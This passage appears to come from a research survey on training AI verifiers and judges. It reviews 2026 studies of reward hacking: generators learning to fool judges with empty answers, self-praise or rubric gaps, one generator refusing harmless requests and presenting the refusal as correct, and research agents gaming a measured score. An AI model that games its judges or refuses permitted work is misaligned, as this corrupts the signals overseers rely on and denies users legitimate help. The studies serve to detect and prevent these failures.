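*AdvancedMathBench* supplies part of the missing comparison. It trained one verifier on the verdict alone and another on how well its whole analysis matched an expert's. On 94 held-out proofs, the second verifier rejected 72.1% of the invalid ones and the first rejected 67.3%. Both accepted about 66% of the valid ones. The difference is encouraging, but it amounts to fewer than five proofs. Adding repaired proofs as examples of correct work helped more, raising the score that balances the two rates from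 66.4 to 79.1. The meta-verifier's task was also easier here, because it could compare each analysis with an expert's. It agreed with human graders 96.7% of the time.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a general-purpose model, V3.2-Speciale, that used these techniques and reached the gold-medal threshold at IMO 2025 and CMO 2025. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) then used V3.2-Speciale to generate about 400,000 examples of proof verification for training another model. The new model could also learn any systematic mistakes in V3.2-Speciale's judgments.

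### Reasons for a preference

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to judges that compare two pieces of writing, using a reward for the judge's reasons, here called Rationale Reward. A reported error in a proof is either real or not, but a judge's reasons for preferring one piece of writing can be true and still irrelevant.

The study used HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people compare two answers and explain their choice. In one case, the user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. The human expert preferred answer B, partly because answer A never named the product and exceeded the limit. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose B as well. Of the expert's four points, o3 made three and o3-mini made none. o3-mini gave B credit for a heading that described the advertisements as under 100 characters, without counting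 the characters itself, and praised the emoji.

GPT-5 split each human explanation into separate points. During training, the judge lists its reasons in order of importance and then picks a winner. Another model matches the judge's reasons to the human ones, using each at most once. The reward is

$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} \times \frac{1}{|R_h|}\sum_k P(k)\,I(k)$$

where $R_{\text{outcome}}$ is 1 for the right verdict and 0 otherwise, and $|R_h|$ is the number of human reasons. $I(k)$ is 1 if the judge's $k$-th reason matches a human one, and $P(k)$ is the share of its first $k$ reasons that match. If there are four human reasons and the judge's first and third reasons match, a correct verdict earns (1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42. If its second and third reasons match instead, it earns (1/2 + 2/3)/4 = 0.29. The judge therefore gains by putting the most important reasons first.

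Wang, Liu and colleagues also ran the comparison that Shao and colleagues left out, training the same models with and without the second factor.

| Judge | Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict only | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict × reasons | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | Verdict only | 84.9% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | Verdict × reasons | 87.1% | 82.0% |

The gains on JudgeBench are the most convincing, because its answers are objectively right or wrong and a judge can't do well there just by imitating the preferences of the HelpSteer3 annotators.

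Training on verdicts alone made the judge's reasons worse. The share of human reasons that the judge recovered fell from 25% to 21%, whereas training with the combined reward raised that share to 37%. Training on verdicts alone also raised the share of the judge's reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other from 18% to 62%, while the combined reward almost eliminated such reasons. On creative writing with different annotators, however, the combined reward raised agreement with human reasons only from 23.9% to 25.3%, so much of the improvement on HelpSteer3 may reflect what its annotators tend to mention.

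Rewarding the reasons alone didn't work either, because the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasons.

### Other ways to check a judge's reasons

Human explanations are expensive, so several methods from 2026 use fewer of them or none. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had Gemini 3 Pro write most of the reference explanations, given the correct verdict. The judge being trained gets a reward of 1 only if its verdict is right and a meta-judge finds that its reasoning agrees with the reference. The paper also reports that training on verdicts alone can make reasoning worse. On HelpSteer3, it raised a 14B judge's accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with unsound reasons rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. With R-Align, accuracy was 76.3% and that share fell to 29.2%.

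Gemini 3 Pro also decided which reasons were unsound in this evaluation. Its own share of unsound reasons was 5.6%, the lowest of all the models tested. It may well be the best judge, but the measure probably also favours models that reason like it.

In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) object to scoring a judge's explanation against any reference explanation, because the reference may omit a good reason, and an explanation that resembles it can still rest on a false claim. Their method, DeCert, breaks the judge's explanation into individual claims. Models then score the explanation on whether the claims are supported, whether they cover the important differences between the answers, and whether they lead to the verdict. The overall score is the cube root of the product of these three scores, so scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.43, whereas their average is 0.63.

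When all the sampled judgments of a pair reach the correct verdict, DeCert trains on the best and worst explanations among them. A Qwen3-8B judge trained this way scored 52.0% on JudgeBench, compared with 48.3% for one trained on verdicts alone. This modest gain suggests that a judge can learn from checks on its reasons even without a reference explanation, although human labels still determine the correct verdicts.

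*EnGRICH* (2026) has a model grade a critique against one to five decisive points about the two answers. The grader doesn't see which answer the judge chose, so the verdict can't influence the grade. A program then computes the score from the grader's labels.

Researchers also disagree about whether to multiply the two rewards. If they are multiplied, a verifier that reaches the wrong verdict learns nothing from its explanation, however good. *OmniVerifier-M1* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested separate rewards on verifiers that look for mistakes in images. These verifiers explain an error by drawing a box around the faulty region, so a simple rule can score the explanation by its overlap with the correct box, without a model to grade it. Separate rewards raised accuracy from 66.1% to 66.8% for one model and from 67.1% to 68.0% for another.

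*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) found the opposite for text. Its judge did slightly worse across seven benchmarks when training could reward a critique despite a wrong verdict. The differences in both studies are mostly below one percentage point, so this choice probably matters less than whether training rewards the explanation at all.

### What the expert labels anchor

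DeepSeek's meta-verifier was rewarded for predicting grades that experts had assigned. If it began to favour analyses that listed many errors, its predictions would match those grades less closely and its reward would fall. Meta-Rewarding had no such outside correction when the model's scores drifted upwards.

Wang, Wang and colleagues tested how much human input helps a model grade critiques. They labelled 49 critiques as sound or unsound and had three models grade them, first without help and then by comparing them with the main points of a human critique.

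| Grader | Accuracy without a human critique | Accuracy with one |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49% | 86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 73% |

The sample is small and the models are old, but the differences are large. Without a human critique, two of the three graders did no better than chance.

DeepSeek's meta-verifier is in between, because it learned from expert grades but grades new analyses without an expert one for reference. Its accuracy may therefore fall as the verifier changes. Wang, Wang and colleagues observed this with MetaRM, a similar model that learned to predict how well a critique would match a human one. When they froze MetaRM, it became less accurate as the judge's critiques changed during training. Updating it on fresh critiques of examples with human explanations kept it accurate. The experts in *DeepSeekMath-V2* graded analyses by an early verifier,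 and later verifiers may make mistakes that those grades don't cover. The risk would be greatest in the last two rounds, which had no human labels.

A proof assistant can replace some of the experts. In *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a model writes each step of a proof in both English and Lean. Steps before the first one that Lean rejects are labelled correct, and that step and all later ones are labelled incorrect. A second model discards proofs in which only the Lean code was at fault. This produced 152,005 labelled steps without human annotation. A 4B verifier trained on them scored 72.8% on Hard2Verify, compared with 63.1% for one trained on a large set of human-labelled solutions. On another benchmark, ProcessBench, the human labels worked better (83.0% against 74.9%).

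These labels can still teach a verifier to report errors that don't exist. When Claude Opus 5 checked 60 steps labeled with one of the two most common types of mathematical error, it judged 26 of them sound. Many of those were probably correct steps whose Lean versions had failed for technical reasons. A formal step that Lean accepts is almost certainly valid, but a rejection is much weaker evidence that the English version is wrong.

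Lean can't label a criticism of an experiment's design, and expert labels are less reliable for these criticisms than for mathematics. A meta-verifier could learn to check whether a paper lacks the control experiment that a critic asks for. Experts may disagree about whether the omission is serious enough to reject the paper, which makes that judgment harder to label. A meta-verifier trained on labels like the initial scores in *TASTE*, where the safety researchers barely agreed, would learn mostly noise.

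## What happens when a generator is trained against a judge

When experts can't supply reliable labels, a developer may train a generator on the verdicts of the most accurate judge available. But the judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor predictor of how the training will turn out, because training changes the generator's answers. Suppose a judge always accepts a certain kind of empty answer, which the generator at first writes once in every thousand attempts. A test of the judge on 500 attempts would more likely than not miss the problem. During training, the empty answer earns the full reward every time it appears, while an honest attempt at a hard problem may earn it one time in five. Each update makes the empty answer more common, until it accounts for most of the reward.

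In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained a generator against a learned reward model, which turns an answer directly into a score. They then scored the generator's outputs with a second, "gold" model that stood in for true quality. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), training past a certain point lowered the gold score, an effect researchers call overoptimisation.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with language models as judges. The researchers used gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge, trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate its 0-to-9 scores, and then trained generators against the small judges. When the small judges scored without reasoning first, most generators eventually got a 9 from their own judge, while their scores from the gold judge rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't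 prevent it.

Agreement with the gold judge on ordinary answers didn't predict which judges would produce generators with high gold scores. A 14B judge that scored without reasoning agreed with the gold judge slightly more (0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement) than a 4B judge that reasoned first (0.86). Yet generators trained against the 14B judge ended with poor gold scores, while those trained against the 4B judge ended with excellent ones. The best of these scores were undeserved, because the generator had learned to fool the gold judge too.

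### Predicting which weakness a generator will find

A judge may have many weaknesses, but a generator can only learn from the ones it happens to hit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) turned this into a prediction in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*. They used GRPO to train a 1.5B model on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, with the only reward coming from a judge that compared each answer with a reference answer. They studied 14 known patterns that can fool such judges without containing any real mathematics, such as stray symbols and bare claims to be correct.

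A pattern's exposure is the number of rewarded answers it should bring in per training step:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times a$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers per step, $p$ is the share of the generator's answers that follow the pattern before training, and $a$ is the share of problems on which the judge accepts the pattern. Each step in these runs had 256 answers, eight for each of 32 problems.

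In one run, the generator produced pattern A in 2.13% of its answers and the judge accepted it 61% of the time, so its exposure was about 3.3 accepted answers per 256 (256 × 0.0213 × 0.61). The judge accepted pattern B 90% of the time, but the generator produced it in only 0.59% of its answers, so its exposure was about 1.4. Only pattern A took hold, which it did by step 60.

Only 19 of 174,760 answers sampled from the untrained model contained such a pattern. Lyu and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing about a quarter of them with the 14 patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They rotated these shares across three starting models so that a pattern's frequency didn't depend on how readily judges accept it.

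They then carried out 36 main runs with seven judges. A pattern took hold in 12 of them, which means that wrong answers of that type that passed the judge rose by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive tests. In all 12 runs, the first pattern to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. Six further runs used generators seeded with only two patterns, and four runs blocked one pattern with a fixed rule. The table shows how often each predictor identified the first pattern to take hold.

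| Predictor | Main runs | Two-pattern runs | Runs with a blocked pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 4 |
| Judge's acceptance rate alone | 6 of 12 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 4 |
| Generator's frequency alone | 2 of 12 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 4 |

The last two columns exaggerate exposure's lead, because Lyu and colleagues chose those cases so that the predictors would disagree. The 12 main runs also used only three starting models. The acceptance rate does nearly as well as exposure on the simpler question of whether a pattern takes hold at all. Given one pattern that took hold and one that didn't, exposure ranked them correctly 97% of the time and the acceptance rate 94%.

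Exposure also explains how a more accurate judge can be easier to exploit. One judge in the study was a version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B that other researchers had fine-tuned to check answers. It was 97.9% accurate on the generator's ordinary answers, compared with 93.3% for the original model. But it accepted two of the empty patterns on more than 60% of problems, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%. On hard problems, generators exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one. The smallest judge, with 0.5 billion parameters, accepted no pattern on more than 0.4% of problems, and no generator exploited it.

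### Why hard problems are riskier

All the exploitation occurred on problems that the untrained generator solved once or twice in eight attempts. No pattern of exploitation became established on easy problems, which it solved five to seven times in eight.

If the judge accepts a share $q$ of a group of eight answers, GRPO gives each accepted answer an advantage, or score relative to the group, of

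$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

An answer's advantage is 2.47 if it is the only one in its group that the judge accepts, and 0.54 if it is one of six. Early in training, the judges that generators could exploit accepted 19% to 23% of answers to hard problems and 61% to 67% of answers to easy ones. An answer that fooled the judge therefore got about 2.6 times as much advantage on a hard problem as on an easy one.

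To spread, a pattern also has to score higher than the average answer to the same problem. If the judge accepts a pattern half the time, training encourages it on hard problems, where the average answer is accepted less often than that, and discourages it on easy ones, where the average answer is accepted more often. Research problems are presumably hard, since honest attempts at them rarely succeed.

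The hard and easy problems came partly from different collections, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast. The larger limitation is that Lyu and colleagues planted the patterns themselves. In three control runs without planted patterns, no pattern took hold in 300 steps. Exposure thus predicts which weakness a generator exploits once it produces the patterns, but not how often generators start producing them on their own. Larger generators may also discover patterns that nobody has listed. Exposure predicts only the first pattern to take hold. In six runs another pattern took hold later, and each time the judge accepted the later pattern more readily.

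### When an imperfect verifier is good enough

Some verifiers make many mistakes and still train a good generator. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8B model to write short programs. They gave each group of answers a fixed chance of having all its test results reversed, and drew these errors afresh each time. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the average score stayed within one percentage point of the 89.0% from error-free training. At 30%, it was about two points lower than with error-free training. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty, which at 20% allows a loss of up to 2.9 points.

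Reversing a whole group turns each advantage $A$ into $-A$. If this happens with probability $p$, the average advantage is $(1-2p)A$, so at $p = 20\%$ the average training signal keeps its direction and 60% of its strength. The errors also don't depend on what the generator writes, so the generator can't learn to cause them.

A model judge's errors depend on what the generator writes. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with a 30B judge, the generator's score peaked at 87.1%, compared with 90.0% for error-free training. With a 4B judge, it peaked at 70.4% and then fell to 65.2%, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. Each result comes from a single run, but the 4B result looks like overoptimisation.

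*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) directly tested the effect of consistent verifier errors by training models on decimal arithmetic with specific mistakes built into an otherwise perfect verifier.

| Verifier's mistake | Effect on the generator's true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rejects correct answers in a common notation | Rises more slowly to a similar level |
| Rejects all answers in English | Rises more slowly still |
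| Accepts numbers close to the right one | Stops rising early |
| Accepts any answer containing a certain polite word | Stops rising early |
| Accepts any answer containing a certain programming term | Falls to nearly zero |

False rejections did little lasting harm because the generator could learn to avoid them. For example, one model learned to answer in Chinese when the verifier rejected English. False acceptances did more harm because training rewarded the generator for exploiting them. Once the verifier accepted nearly everything, GRPO had no differences in reward left to learn from.

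Whether training plateaued or collapsed depended on the behaviour that accompanied each trigger. Answers with the polite word still contained sound arithmetic, but when the generator used the programming term, it wrote code that it couldn't run and made up the output. Egashira and colleagues found the same pattern with many other phrases. Rewarding a phrase that was common from the start led to collapse if the phrase appeared mostly in wrong answers, and to a plateau if it appeared mostly in right ones. Phrases that were rare and appeared mostly in wrong answers tended to disappear.

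A verifier with a lower initial error rate can even produce a worse generator. One that accepted near misses only on one side of the correct number made fewer mistakes at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but the generator trained against it turned out worse, probably because the one-sided errors taught it to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

However, consistent false acceptances don't always spread during training. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5B model on programming tasks with about three tests each, which let some wrong programs pass every time. A second copy trained on the same tasks with about 105 tests each. The weak tests inflated the training score by 8.4 points, but after 400 steps the two copies differed by only 0.2 points on new tasks, with an upper bound of 0.75. The share of wrongly rewarded programs didn't grow during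 training.

A likely reason is that these errors were specific to each task. A wrong program that passes the three tests for one task doesn't help with the next, so the generator had no general trick to learn. By contrast, empty answers and flattering phrases work on almost any task. Zhang found similar results with two other small models, but a larger generator, or one trained for longer, might learn what weak tests have in common.

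### Judges that overrate the work

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of verifier error. A 4B model has to explain why an access-control program allowed or blocked an action, citing the features that decided the outcome, such as the user's role. Another program can compute those features, so the true score is exact. The model's explanations scored 0.73 before training. The table shows their true scores after training with different verifiers, with two figures where there were two runs.

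| Verifier used in training | True score afterwards |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Works from slightly outdated rules | 0.88, 0.84 |
| Language model | 0.87 |
| Checks only the decision, not the reasons | 0.71 |
| Misreads each feature with 15% probability | 0.68, 0.65 |
| Checks only that the cited features are sufficient | 0.67, 0.64 |

The last verifier is optimistic and overrates explanations on average. It does not penalize irrelevant features, so the generator learned to cite nearly all of them. One explanation listed eight features when only three mattered. In the first of the two runs, the verifier scored explanations at 0.94 when their true score was 0.67. The verifier with outdated rules often gave the wrong score but usually ranked explanations correctly, and GRPO depends mainly on the ranking.

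The errors behind the 15% result have a different structure from those in Plesner and colleagues' work, which may explain why the two results seem to contradict each other. Each explanation involves ten features, so about 80% of explanations contained at least one misreading. The misreadings differed between answers in the same group, which scrambled the group's ranking. Reversing whole groups, by contrast, inverts the ranking in the occasional group and leaves the rest intact.

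For the same amount of misranking, optimistic verifiers did about 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones. A second implementation gave a ratio of 3.2, with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size. The sufficiency check also did much less damage in that implementation, 0.02 to 0.10 points instead of 0.22, and Arunkumar and colleagues could not explain why.

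### Rubrics and their gaps

For work with no single right answer, developers increasingly give the judge a rubric and use the weighted share of satisfied criteria as the reward. This makes the reward easier to inspect, but the generator can still learn to exploit flaws in the judge. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a known bias to a rubric judge, such as a bonus for answers containing self-praise. In six of eight settings the generator learned to collect the bonus, starting between steps 68 and 478. It started earliest when good answers already tended to contain the rewarded feature. On health questions, the generator scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without the bonus, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise.

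Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied judges without planted biases. They trained a 7B generator on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger gpt-oss-120b as the judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the same answers but had no influence on training.

When the judge, GPT-4o-mini, graded the untrained generator's medical answers, it wrongly credited about 10% of the criteria. During training, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at criteria that the judge had newly credited since the previous check. All three panel members rejected 39% of these at first and 65% by the end. The initial 39% is partly due to chance, because a verdict that flips at random also counts as new credit, but the increase shows that the generator was learning to exploit the judge. With gpt-oss-120b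 as the judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They credited a criterion when the answer met only part of it, when they could infer a point that the answer never stated, or when the answer only discussed the right topic.

A better judge can't fix a rubric that omits something important. When the panel applied the rubric, it preferred the medical answers of the generator trained with gpt-oss-120b to those of the untrained generator on 86% of questions. Without the rubric, it preferred the untrained generator's answers on 78%. The trained generator's answers were more complete, but less accurate and much longer. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% went to checking that claims were true or that unwanted content was absent.

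Adding up criteria scores also lets a paper make up for failing a critical criterion by meeting easy ones, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes. If a rubric gives three points for a valid control experiment and one point for each of six presentation criteria, a paper without the control can still score 67%. One alternative is to group criteria and give credit only if a paper satisfies all the criteria in a group.

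### Auditing and patching before training

Measuring exposure takes much less compute than training. Lyu and colleagues used 4,000 sampled answers from the generator, about 5% of the number in one training run, and the judge's verdicts on each pattern for 471 problems. This kind of audit can find only the patterns that researchers think to test.

An audit can also test how often a judge prefers the worse of two answers. An audit of Arunkumar and colleagues' language-model judge found that it misranked only 9% of pairs and slightly underrated explanations on average. The generator did about as well as with exact rewards, although the researchers had informally expected it to exploit the judge, which overrated explanations at the start. This is encouraging, but it is one run on a task with known answers, and such an audit needs known answers to determine which explanation is worse.

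Zhang's audit ran 16 sample programs per task through both the weak and the strong tests. The results predicted quite well which tasks would later reward wrong programs (a rank correlation of 0.80), but those rewards did no measurable harm.

A developer can look for unknown weaknesses by optimising the generator's instructions instead of its weights. A second model reads the generator's attempts and their scores, then rewrites the instructions to raise the score. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, tried this on tasks with exploitable rewards. When the new instructions made the generator exploit a reward often, they usually described the trick in plain language. Removing those passages reduced the exploitation and raised the true score. In most of the experiments, Biddulph and Carroll explicitly asked the second model to look for exploits, as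 an auditor would want. The tricks were simple, however, and a subtler one might be harder to describe.

Fixing a single weakness achieves little if others remain. Lyu and colleagues blocked one pattern in each of four runs, and the generator still exploited the judge every time. In two runs, they blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, and the first pattern to be exploited stayed the same. In the other two, they blocked the pattern that had taken hold before, and a different one replaced it only 10 or 20 steps later. A patch therefore has to cover every pattern with substantial exposure.

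Other fixes change the rubric itself. *RubricArmor* corrects defects in the rubric before training starts, and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random subset of criteria at every step, so that the rubric the generator is trained against keeps changing. With either method, the judge may still accept an answer because it is flattering.

### Retraining the judge or adding a second one

Retraining a judge on ordinary answers can make it less robust, as happened with the fine-tuned DeepSeek judge. Retraining it on the answers that the generator has learned to write would make more sense, but neither Lyu and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues updated their judges during training. The closest evidence comes from J-Zero's judge and MetaRM, which both worked better when they kept learning during training than when they were frozen. Both had something besides their own verdicts to correct them,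 unlike the judge in Meta-Rewarding, whose scores drifted upwards.

A held-out judge, whose scores are never used as rewards, can at least show when to stop training. *Rubric Dropout* recommends a stronger judge from another model family, applied every 20 steps to questions unlike those used in training. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the score on an outside benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, but nothing in the training judge's score indicated that the run should stop.

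Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They had the generator write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood rose as the generator learned the rubric, and in every run it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. But it measures progress towards the rubric, so it can't be used to detect an incomplete rubric.

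Held-out judges can fail as well. Liu and colleagues trained a Llama 3.1 8B generator against the 4B reasoning judge, and it learned to refuse harmless requests and present the refusal as correct. The gold judge gave these answers high scores, and instructions written to catch the trick didn't stop it. On a creative writing benchmark, GPT-4.1 rated the generator's answers above Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time.

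Liu and colleagues trained the 4B judge on the gold judge's written reasoning, so the two probably shared blind spots. Generators trained against judges that learned to reason without those examples fooled only the training judge. GPT-4.1 had no part in the training, but it comes from the same company as the gold judge. A held-out judge from another family may be safer, though models from different companies also share many errors. A person who read a few of the refusals would have noticed the problem.

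### Adding checks against the truth

Some parts of a task have exact answers even when the whole does not. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on everyday jobs in a simulated phone, such as updating contacts or scheduling events. Whenever an agent's action changes something, the verifier compares that action with a list of correct ones. A program checks order, timing and exact details such as identifiers, and a model judges only free text, such as the wording of a message.

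On 450 human-labelled attempts, 99% of those the verifier passed were correct, compared with 53% of those passed by a model judge working alone. The verifier also passed more of the correct attempts (95% against 83%). The attempts were a fixed set, so the result doesn't show how accurate the verifier would be with a generator trained to satisfy it. Exact checks can also reward the wrong thing; for example, Anthropic's research agents gamed a measured score.

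A developer can also use a perfect verifier in only some training steps. Egashira and colleagues did this in one step out of ten, which removed most of the damage in the runs that had stopped improving early. The generator usually kept doing what had triggered false acceptances, but with correct arithmetic. In the run that had collapsed, one step in ten only slowed the collapse, and preventing it required a perfect verifier in every second step.

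Checking steps in this way is practical for arithmetic, where a program supplies the true answer. Egashira and colleagues' runs had up to 500 steps with 256 answers each. In a 500-step run, checking one step in ten takes 12,800 correct verdicts, and checking every second step takes 64,000, far more than experts could supply for research papers.
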